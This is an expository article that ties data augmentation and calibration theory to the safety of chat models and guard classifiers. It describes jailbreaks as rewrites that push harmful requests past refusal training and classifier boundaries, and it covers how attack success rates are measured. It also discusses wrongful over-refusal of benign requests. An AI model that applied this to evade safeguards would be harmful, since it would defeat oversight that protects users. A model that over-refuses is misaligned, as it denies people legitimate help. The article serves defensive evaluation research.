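# Data augmentation and the evasion of AI safeguards

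## What augmentation, calibration and safety training are

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples as well as on the originals. For example, developers can mirror, crop or recolour a photograph of a cat, and a network trained on all the versions handles new photographs better. The idea goes back at least to the early 1990s, and most strong image classifiers depend on it. Researchers now also apply it to the safety of chat models, by training a model to refuse the same harmful request in several wordings.

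Attackers can also alter requests. A harmful request in a new style or format sometimes gets an answer that the plain version would not, and many of these alterations are the same kinds that augmentation uses. Training on altered requests might therefore remove the weakness, or the weakness might turn up somewhere else. Judging which happens requires some terms from image classification, where most of the mathematics comes from, and some from chat-model safety.

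### What an augmentation assumes

Every ordinary augmentation rests on an assumption about which changes to an input should leave the answer alone. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, give the homely version: "a slightly translated cat is still a cat", where "translated" means shifted sideways. In symbols, if $f$ gives the right answer for an input $x$, and $g$ is a transformation such as a shift or a mirror flip, the assumption is

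$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Mathematicians say that $f$ is invariant under $g$. Ordinary training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise the average loss (the penalty for wrong answers) over $n$ examples. Augmented training minimises an average over the examples and over the transformations as well:

$$\bar R_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[L(\theta, gX_i)\big].$$

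Here $X_i$ is an example together with its label, and $L$ is the loss. The training program picks a new random $g$ for each example at each step, which over many steps has the same effect as computing the inner average in full.

Chen and colleagues proved that when the invariance holds exactly, the averaging reduces variance, so the fitted model depends less on which examples are in the data set. When the invariance holds only roughly, the averaging still reduces variance but also introduces a bias, and augmentation can then do more harm than good. For example, a handwritten 6 is still a 6 when tilted slightly, but half a turn makes it a 9, so a model trained on upside-down sixes labeled "6" learns something false.

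Augmentation also prepares a model only for the kinds of change it includes. *Style Augmentation* (Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, 2018) describes it as explicitly teaching invariance to whichever transform the trainer uses. *STaDA* (2019) gives the example of a data set in which most of the cars are red, so a classifier learns to associate cars with redness. Mirror flips don't help, because a mirrored red car is still red. Someone has to notice the problem and recolour the cars. Similarly, training a model on harmful requests in ten styles doesn't prepare it for an eleventh unless it learns something more general than those ten styles.

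### Mixup and CutMix

Most augmentations alter a single example and keep its label, as Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*. Mixup and CutMix combine two examples and change the label as well.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to average two training examples, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and to average their labels with the same weight:

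$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. Suppose $x_i$ is a dog, $x_j$ is a cat and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture gets brightness 170, the other pixels blend the same way, and the label becomes 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. The program draws each new $\lambda$ at random from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. A single setting, $\alpha$, controls the strength of the blending. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, nearly every blend is almost entirely one picture, and when $\alpha = 1$, all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely.

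Zhang and colleagues objected that ordinary augmentation assumes an example's near neighbours share its class, so it doesn't cover the region between classes. Mixup fills in that region. It pushes the model's output to change linearly from dog to cat, which also affects the model's confidence.

Mixup pictures look like double exposures. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, thought this unnatural and pasted a rectangle from one image into the other instead:

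$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B.$$

$M$ is a mask with a 1 at each pixel that comes from image $A$ and a 0 at each pixel that comes from image $B$, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the pasted box has sides $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with $\lambda = 0.75$, the box is 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, so the label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Park, Yun and Chun, 2022) puts both methods into one formula, in which mixup is the case where every pixel of the mask is $\lambda$.

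Mixup and CutMix both raise accuracy. Yun and colleagues trained the same network three ways on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Its error was 23.68% without mixing, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix.

The mixed labels are guesses, though. If the pasted quarter shows only the grass behind the cat, the label still moves a quarter of the way to "cat". For mixup, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, argue that a blended label is more likely to be wrong when the two examples are further apart. Proportional labels look especially doubtful for safety text, because a long harmless document with one harmful request in it is a harmful prompt, even if the request makes up only 5% of the words.

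### Style transfer and paraphrase

Style transfer changes the look of an image, or the way a text is written, but keeps the content, so the label stays the same.

The neural version comes from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. They started from a network that had already learned to recognise objects. Its higher layers respond to the objects in a picture and their arrangement, and this served as the measure of content. Correlations between the responses of different filters capture texture and colour wherever they occur in the picture, and this served as the measure of style. The algorithm begins with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the content matches a photograph and the style matches a painting, by minimising

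$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in mixup.) Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that content and style do not separate completely. With enough weight on style, the photograph's content almost disappears. Jackson and colleagues used the technique for augmentation by choosing styles at random, which changes texture, contrast and colour but preserves shapes.

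*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) gives three criteria for style transfer in text: the output must have a different style, keep the content, and read as if a person wrote it. Its example turns "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?" This arguably changes more than the style, though the definition requires only similar content, "for some definition of 'similar'". A later survey, *Style Transfer* (2025), still lists content preservation as an open difficulty. Paraphrasing is a milder change. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) describes it as rewriting with different words and structures while keeping the meaning the same, and uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to produce the rewrites in bulk.

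Both are meant to be meaning-preserving transformations, which change a text without changing the correct answer or the safety verdict. When they fail, the old label is wrong for the new text, as with the upside-down 6.

### Decision boundaries and calibration

A classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its choice switches from one class to another. To get a harmful request past a safety classifier, an attacker must change the request so that it crosses this boundary but keeps what makes it useful.

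Calibration is a separate matter. It is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) put it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

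$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 of them at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. In the first group 75% are right, so the gap is 0.15. In the second group 60% are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is

$$0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

A safety classifier can have a low ECE and still fail to detect harmful prompts. If 5% of the prompts it receives are harmful and it labels every prompt "safe" with 95% confidence, its ECE is zero, but it catches none of the harmful ones. ECE is also an average, so severe overconfidence on a rare kind of input barely raises it.

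Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were mostly overconfident, and that a very simple repair worked well. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores $z$ by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. With $T = 2$, it drops to 0.73. The engineer fits $T$ on labelled data held back from training. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, fitting this one number cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

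Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, so the highest score stays highest and the model picks the same class. An input that crossed the decision boundary before scaling still crosses it afterwards. If an operator blocks prompts only above some confidence level, scaling changes which prompts are blocked at that level, but with two classes, shifting the level would have the same effect.

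Temperature scaling also assumes that future inputs resemble the data used to fit $T$, as Guo and colleagues state. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as inputs drifted away from the training data. Attackers cause such drift deliberately when they rewrite inputs. Bouniot and colleagues point out that temperature scaling can also change how methods rank on calibration, so a comparison should state whether it was made before or after scaling.

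### Refusals, safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests, using prompts paired with the desired replies. For example, the training set in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) pairs 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals. It also has helpful answers to 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without these harmless examples, a model could score perfectly by refusing everything. Developers can train the model to imitate the replies, to imitate replies that first reason about safety, or to prefer good replies over bad ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared these three methods on three open models. No method achieved all three of their goals: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that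 small edits can correct.

The characteristic side effect is wrongful refusal, or over-refusal, in which the model declines a request that "sounds harmful but is actually benign" (*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, 2026). Partly for this reason, OpenAI has moved away from all-or-nothing refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that GPT-5's training scored each reply for safety and helpfulness and rewarded the product of the two scores, so that a partial but safe answer could earn credit. They also wanted to avoid refusals that depend on how malicious a request sounds, because such refusals are brittle.

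Under their policy, a model should refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even when the information itself would be allowed. If a rewrite drops the stated intent, the information requested is the same, but the correct label may be different. So whoever builds augmented safety data has to consider the policy as well as the text when deciding which rewrites preserve the label.

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that classifies prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. *SalamahBench* (2026) distinguishes classifiers that check the user's prompt before the chat model sees it from classifiers that check the output, either as a whole or token by token as it appears. A written list of hazards usually defines what counts as harmful. For Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, according to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), the list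 includes replies that encourage violent crime, reveal sensitive private information or help create indiscriminate weapons. Training data again need harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier trained on harmful prompts, plainly harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that share the topic or vocabulary of a specific harm and differ only in intent.

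A classifier that reads the prompt measures something very different from one that reads the reply. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven models and found that at least 93% of the replies to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Blocking every such prompt would mostly have blocked safe exchanges. Presumably many of those replies were refusals, so the figure also reflects the effect of refusal training on undisguised prompts.

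A jailbreak is an input altered so that a safety-trained model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful prompts, first unaltered to provide a baseline and then with known attacks applied. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points, which they call the Resilience Gap. The mean gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, but three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Those three may be robust to the attacks, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

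Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. It can mislead in several ways. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one released model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful prompts with no attack, so a 75% success rate against that model would be little evidence that the attack works. The test prompts may also not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises this objection to a reported success rate of over 0.80 on "political activities", because a model could answer many of the prompts without breaking any sensible rule.

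Repeated attempts also inflate the measured success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.05$, that is 64% over twenty attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an attack worked. If the judge wrongly reports success on 2% of replies, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about a third of requests after twenty attempts each. These figures are rough because attempts and judge errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but success rates measured with different numbers of attempts or different judges are not comparable.

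### Closed or moved

Suppose a developer adds transformed requests to a model's safety data, and failures on those transformations fall. The gap has closed if three rates of failure have come down: on the transformations used in training, on held-out transformations (kinds of change that were absent from training), and under an adaptive attacker, who adjusts to the particular defence. Wrongful refusals must not have risen to pay for it. The gap has moved if the failures turn up again in any one of those places. Some invented numbers show the difference:

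| | Before | Closed | Moved to other transformations | Moved to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, trained transformations | 40% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Attack success, held-out transformations | 40% | 7% | 38% | 6% |
| Attack success, adaptive attacker | 70% | 15% | 68% | 12% |
| Wrongful refusals | 5% | 5% | 5% | 30% |

Nothing has got worse in the third of the four numerical columns. The attacker switches to a different rewrite and does about as well as before. A fall in attack success on the trained transformations alone is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard is harder to evade.

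The held-out test requires knowing what was in the training data, which companies seldom publish for the models they release. An outsider can try an unusual transformation on a commercial model but can't be sure that it was new to the model. Experimenters who train their own models can be sure, but those models are often smaller than commercial ones and have simpler safety training.

Testing against an adaptive attacker is even harder. A fixed list of known attacks, such as the one Maple and colleagues used, doesn't react to the defence, and a weak attacker's failure is little evidence that the defence works. A result is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with the number of attempts the attacker had and how much access to the model. Whether a gap is "closed" is also a matter of degree. A defence that raises the number of attempts needed for a successful attack from ten to ten thousand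 is an improvement, even if the success rate at unlimited effort is still 100%.

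## What has been proved about training on mixed examples

A theorem about augmentation holds for every data set that meets its assumptions, including data sets nobody has tried, but those assumptions are usually strong. Most of the results below concern classifiers with two classes and one or two layers, and several require the data to form two bell-shaped clusters. Within those limits, they describe fairly exactly how mixing examples affects a model's scores, decision boundary and confidence.

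### Mixup as ordinary training plus penalties

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, showed that mixup training is roughly ordinary training with extra terms in the loss. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed mixup.)

The derivation begins with a trick about labels. The usual classification losses are linear in the label, so training on "0.7 dog, 0.3 cat" has the same average effect as training on "dog" 70% of the time and on "cat" 30% of the time. After this swap, every example keeps its own label $y_i$, and its input moves part of the way towards another training input $r$, chosen at random:

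$$x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i).$$

The swap also makes large values of $\lambda$ more common, because a picture that is mostly dog keeps the label "dog" more often. With mixup's $\alpha$ set to 1, the average $\lambda$ becomes 2/3, so the input moves a third of the way on average.

If the moves are small, ordinary calculus approximates their effect. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, and let $q_i$ be the probability of class 1 that the model computes from $f(x_i)$. The gradient $\nabla f$ records how fast the score changes as each input number changes, and the Hessian $\nabla^2 f$ records how fast the gradient itself changes. For the logistic loss, the standard loss for two classes, the result is

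$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L_{\text{ordinary}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3,$$

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_r[r - x_i],$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (r-x_i))^2\big],$$

$$R_3 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i (q_i-y_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(r-x_i)^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)(r-x_i)\big].$$

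$R_1$ discourages large scores. The factor $q_i - y_i$ is the prediction error, and $r - x_i$ points, on average, from the example to the middle of the data. In a linear model with the data centred on zero, $R_1$ for a correctly classified example is proportional to the error times the size of the score.

$R_2$ discourages steep slopes in the model's score. It squares the change in score as the input moves from one example toward another, and weights that square by $q_i(1-q_i)$, which is largest at the decision boundary and close to zero where the model is confident.

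$R_3$ depends on the network's curvature and can be positive or negative, so it isn't strictly a penalty. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so networks built from them are piecewise linear and $R_3$ is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose there are two training examples, $x = 1$ with label 1 and $x = -1$ with label 0, and the score is $f(x) = \theta x$. At $\theta = 2$ the ordinary loss is 0.127. $R_1$ adds 0.079 and $R_2$ adds 0.070, for a total of 0.276. The exact mixup loss is 0.320, so the approximation misses about a seventh of it, because a third of the way to another example isn't really a small move. Zhang and colleagues compared the exact and approximate losses on a small two-dimensional data set and found them close.

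The expansion also gives a bound on the gap between training loss and test loss. For generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, the mixup bound grows with the number of directions in which the data vary. The comparable bound for an ordinary penalty on large weights grows with the full number of input dimensions. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers. If such pictures varied in only 50 directions, the mixup bound would be about eight times smaller, other factors being equal. If they varied in all 3,072, mixup would have no advantage.

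### What this implies about small attacks

In the classic attack on an image classifier, the attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier gets the picture wrong. Suppose the attacker can add any change of length at most $\eta$ to the input. For a linear score, the worst loss the attacker can cause is approximately

$$\ell + \eta\,|q-y|\,\|\theta\| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,q(1-q)\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

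where $\ell$ is the loss without an attack. This has the same shape as the mixup expansion: an error times a slope, plus $q(1-q)$ times a squared slope. In the linear case the first-order terms match exactly when

$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;\|x_i\|\;|\cos(\theta, x_i)|,$$

where the cosine measures how closely the example lines up with the direction in which the score changes fastest.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the model classifies every training example correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under attacks of about this size. Lowering the mixup loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack. The same holds for ReLU networks, with the gradient in place of $\theta$.

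The size of attack covered depends on that cosine, which can be very small. In a test with 100 random data points and a small ReLU network, the smallest cosine was 0.00002 before training and 0.061 afterwards. With $\alpha = 1$, a cosine of 0.061 covers attacks of about 2% of the length of the shortest example. Some points had cosines above 0.8, which covers attacks of more than a quarter of that length.

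The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. A misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.276, as in the tiny example above, would allow 40% of the attacked examples to be misclassified. In that case, an attack of the covered size actually changes neither example's classification. The theorem bounds an approximation to the loss, averaged over the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular new input is safe. Zhang and colleagues limit the conclusion to small attacks, typically ones computed in a single step, and leave attacks that take many steps to future work.

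### How CutMix differs

Park and colleagues extended the expansion to every method that combines two images with a mask. $R_1$ stays the same for all of them. The slope and curvature terms now involve pairs of pixels, $j$ and $k$, and each pair has its own coefficient. For the slopes, the central part is

$$\sum_{j,k} a_{jk}\;\partial_j f\;\partial_k f\;\big(\mathbb{E}_r[r_j r_k] + x_{ij}x_{ik}\big), \qquad a_{jk} = \mathbb{E}_M\big[(1-M_j)(1-M_k)\big].$$

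Here $\partial_j f$ is the change in the score per unit change in pixel $j$, and $1 - M_j$ is the share of pixel $j$ that comes from the other image. The curvature term weights the entries of the Hessian by the same $a_{jk}$.

Mixup mixes every pixel in the same proportion, so $a_{jk} = (1-\lambda)^2$ for every pair, which is 0.0625 at $\lambda = 0.75$. For CutMix, $a_{jk}$ is the probability that both pixels fall inside the pasted box. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always both inside or both outside, so their coefficient averages about 0.25 over the picture. In a 224 by 224 image the box has sides of 112 pixels, so two pixels further apart than that in either direction cannot both be inside, and their coefficient is zero.

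When all the coefficients are equal, the double sum is the square of one total over the whole picture, so a rise in the score from one corner can cancel a fall from another. Under CutMix the distant pairs drop out, so this cancellation can't happen. Training then penalizes heavy reliance on any one patch, even if another patch would have balanced it.

Neither penalty is better in general. Park and colleagues proved that if mask values may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, a mask exists to produce any coefficients within a very wide range. They also compared CutMix and mixup on 100 classes of ImageNet. When the training pictures showed small objects, CutMix reached 64.4% accuracy and mixup 58.3%. When the pictures were close crops with large objects, mixup was slightly ahead, 67.7% to 67.0%.

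There is a similar informal robustness result for CutMix, but its approximation is harder to trust than the one for mixup because it assumes small changes, and CutMix replaces every pixel in a box. The numerical check used logistic regression on two-dimensional points, which are much simpler than photographs.

### Finding the decision boundary

The expansion describes the slope of the score around the training examples, but it doesn't show whether the boundary ends up in the right place. Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, asked how many examples a linear classifier needs to place the boundary correctly.

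The data form two bell-shaped clouds, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with covariance $\Sigma/\kappa$. The matrix $\Sigma$ sets the shape of the clouds, and $\kappa$ sets how tight they are, so a large $\kappa$ means well-separated classes. The best possible boundary is the plane perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This plane is at a right angle to the line between the centres if the clouds are round, but it tilts if they are stretched at a slant to that line.

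With ordinary training, the number of examples needed to find the tilt grows at least exponentially in $\kappa$. With fewer examples, a straight boundary almost certainly separates the training examples perfectly, and gradient descent (the standard training method) converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends little on the shape of the clouds. With mixup, a number of examples proportional to $\kappa^2$ is enough. Raising $\kappa$ from 5 to 10 multiplies $\kappa^2$ by 4 and $e^{\kappa}$ by about 148. The theorems give only these growth rates, not the number of examples needed for any particular task.

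When the clouds of examples are far apart, they are easier to classify but the boundary is harder to find, because hardly any examples lie between them and a great many boundaries fit the data perfectly. Mixup creates examples in that gap.

The blended labels also stop the weights from growing. Consider a blend of two examples from opposite classes with label 0.5. If the model gives it a score $s$, the loss is

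$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{-s}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+e^{s}).$$

The loss on a midpoint between two examples with opposite labels is lowest at $s = 0$, where it equals 0.693, and rises to 2.02 at $s = 4$ or $s = -4$. For an unblended example with label 1, the loss is only 0.018 at $s = 4$ and keeps falling as the score rises. Ordinary training can therefore always reduce the loss on well-separated examples by making the weights larger. But larger weights multiply every score, so a midpoint slightly off the boundary then gets a large score and a large loss.

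The midpoint of $\mu$ and $-\mu$ is zero, and a linear score through the origin is zero there however large the weights are. Exact midpoints therefore can't limit the weights on their own, so Oh and Yun require some blends in other proportions. For a blend with label 0.7, for example, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.85 and rises on both sides. In the two-point example, the ordinary loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, while the exact mixup loss is lowest at about $\theta = 3.5$, where the model's confidence on each training example is 97%. In the theorem, the best weights grow in proportion to $\kappa$ under ordinary training but stay bounded under mixup.

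A better boundary may not noticeably improve test accuracy. When the clouds are well separated, even a badly tilted boundary misclassifies very few ordinary examples. The tilt matters for inputs between the clouds, which ordinary users rarely submit but an attacker might.

CutMix does worse in this setting. Oh and Yun proved that the number of examples needed to train with CutMix-style masks doesn't grow with $\kappa$, but that this training can converge to the wrong boundary. For very tight clouds, the learned boundary depends only on $\mu$, so it misses the tilt. In a simulation with 500 training examples, ordinary training found the best boundary at $\kappa = 0.5$ but missed it at $\kappa = 2$. At both values of $\kappa$, Mixup came close and training with masks missed.

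The same two researchers, Oh and Yun (2024), later reached nearly the opposite conclusion about CutMix in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*. They studied a two-layer network on inputs made of patches. One patch holds a feature that determines the label, such as a cat's face or tail, and the others hold noise. The features range from common to rare. With ordinary training, the network learns the common features and memorises the noise in the remaining examples. With Cutout, which blanks out patches, it also learns some of the rare features. With CutMix, it learns even the rarest, because CutMix pushes the network to respond about equally to every patch.

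That proof partly answers the worry about pasting in only the grass behind the cat. The network still learns even though the mixed label depends on the number of patches pasted, whether or not they carry the feature. The two results on CutMix differ because they assume different kinds of data. In the 2023 model, every coordinate can carry part of the signal, and cutting and pasting breaks up the combinations. However, even the "extremely rare" features of the 2024 model appear in a nontrivial fraction of the training set, so the theorem doesn't cover a feature that is absent from the training data.

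### When mixup helps calibration

Four of the five researchers behind the mixup expansion went on to study confidence. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, used two round clouds, centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ with spread $\sigma$, and a very simple classifier. With labels $y_i$ of $1$ and $-1$, it averages the examples,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i y_i,$$

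and it states a confidence of $1/(1+\exp(-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2))$ that $x$ belongs to class 1.

The result depends on $p/n$, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. When $p/n$ is in a certain middle range, mixup with a suitable strength lowers the expected calibration error. When $p/n$ is close to zero, mixup at any fixed strength raises it. Another theorem shows that the benefit of a little mixup increases with $p/n$ when the clouds' centres are far enough apart.

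The reason is visible in the formulas. Random noise in the examples makes $\hat\theta$ too long, by about $\sigma^2 p/n$ in squared length. The stated log-odds (the exponent in the confidence formula, with its sign reversed) are then too large by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2\,p/n}{\|\theta^*\|^2}.$$

Mixup shrinks $\hat\theta$. With $\alpha = 1$ it multiplies it by about 2/3, whatever $p/n$ happens to be. Suppose $\sigma$ and $\|\theta^*\|$ are both 1, and take an input that the ordinary classifier places in class 1 with confidence 0.88:

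| $p/n$ | Ordinary confidence | Confidence with mixup | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

When there are as many parameters as examples, the classifier is overconfident, and mixup removes more than half of that overconfidence. With a hundred examples per parameter, the classifier is barely overconfident to begin with, and mixup makes it underconfident. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR images.

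In this model, mixup has almost exactly the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$, so it also leaves every input on the same side of the decision boundary.

Mixup still gives the lower calibration error if the clouds move after training, provided that the classes don't become much easier to tell apart. But this result only compares the two classifiers and doesn't limit how large either one's error can be. For example, both would be confidently wrong if the clouds swapped places.

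*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) shows that temperature scaling can fail when classes overlap, so that some inputs are half one class and half another. A network that has memorised its training labels assigns nearly all the probability to one class at one such input and to the other class at the next. A temperature high enough to correct this overconfidence spreads the probability over all the classes, when the right answer is an even split between two of them. With many classes and substantial overlap, even the best temperature leaves such a network no better than random guessing.

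Chidambaram and Ge proved that a modified mixup can calibrate well on some of these problems. It blends $d+1$ inputs at a time, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, so each blend for CIFAR would need 3,073 images. They call this unreasonable in practice and conjecture that blending two inputs is enough for real networks. Safety labels presumably overlap too, wherever careful reviewers disagree about a prompt. The many-class part of the result doesn't apply to a classifier with only two labels, though, because an even split is the correct prediction where two classes overlap.

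### Flat minima

The results so far each depend on a particular way of mixing. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, AAAI 2026) proves a more general theorem. It covers every augmentation that keeps the label, so it doesn't directly cover mixup or CutMix.

Training ends at a minimum, a setting of the parameters where the loss is low. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little. The first step of the argument is that a small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the parameters. A model that does well on every input near its training examples should therefore also do well after any small change to its parameters.

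The condition on the augmentation is that it can produce every input within some distance $\gamma$ of the original:

$$P(\tilde{x} \mid x) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } \|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \gamma, \text{ for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Under this condition, the sharpest perfect solution on the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest one on the original data. The two may be equally flat, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee an improvement.

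Jackson and colleagues' style augmentation, which randomly restyles images, fails the condition in practice. On CIFAR-10, about 9.6% of the pictures from AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of one image, lay within a distance of 0.5 of the original. For style augmentation the share was zero to four decimal places. AugMix gave flatter minima than ordinary training on all six flatness measurements across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while style augmentation did so on three. The measured robustness followed a similar pattern. The condition is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary for robustness, so an augmentation that fails it may still improve robustness.

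Yoo and Yoon then bound the error on a new distribution $T$, when the training data come from $D$:

$$\text{error on } T \;<\; \text{training error} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Div}(D,T) + \text{a complexity term}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ reduces the complexity term but has no effect on $\text{Div}(D,T)$, which measures how differently the two distributions spread their probability and can be as large as 2. If every training input is a photograph and every new input is a painting, the distributions don't overlap, $\text{Div}(D,T)$ is 2, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

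### Large rewrites and models that refuse

The bounds on attacks usually don't cover an attacker who rewrites a harmful request. They apply to changes of limited size around the training examples, and a request in an unusual format may be far from all of them. Mixup doesn't produce such inputs either, because every blend lies on a line between two training examples. Blending two plainly worded requests, for example, doesn't produce one in verse.

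The mathematics also fits text badly. No sentence lies 1% of the way from one wording to another, so the flat-minima condition can't hold for the words themselves. A trainer can instead apply mixup to the numbers that represent a sentence inside a network. Zhang and colleagues extended their bound on test loss to a two-layer network trained this way, but they didn't extend their bound on attacks. Such a bound would need to cover how far a paraphrase moves those numbers, which may be a long way even when the meaning hardly changes.

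A safety classifier resembles the models in these theorems because it gives one score for two classes. A chat model has no single score whose slope a penalty could reduce, because it produces its reply one token at a time and whether it has refused depends on the whole reply. It is also unclear what a label halfway between refusing and complying would mean.

Refusal training also starts from a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, whereas the theorems concern models that fit mixed examples from the start. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers had studied mixup's benefits only in models trained with it, and had not worked out how an already trained model responds to blended inputs. That gap concerns image-style blends, the simplest case. None of these theorems covers refusals under rewritten prompts, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

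## Calibration experiments on image classifiers

According to the calibration theorem of Zhang and colleagues, mixup can improve or worsen calibration, depending on how much data a model has per parameter. Results from experiments on image classifiers are also mixed. The first large set of experiments, in 2019, found that mixup improved calibration, but over the next few years other researchers found several conditions under which it doesn't. Most of this work predates 2025 and used convolutional networks much smaller than current models, so it is better evidence about why mixup changes confidence than about how much it would change the confidence of a model released today.

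### The first results

The belief that mixup improves calibration comes mainly from *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati et al., 2019). The experiments covered several networks trained on four small-image datasets (STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST) and two larger networks trained on ImageNet. Ordinary training tended to leave the networks overconfident, and mixup brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

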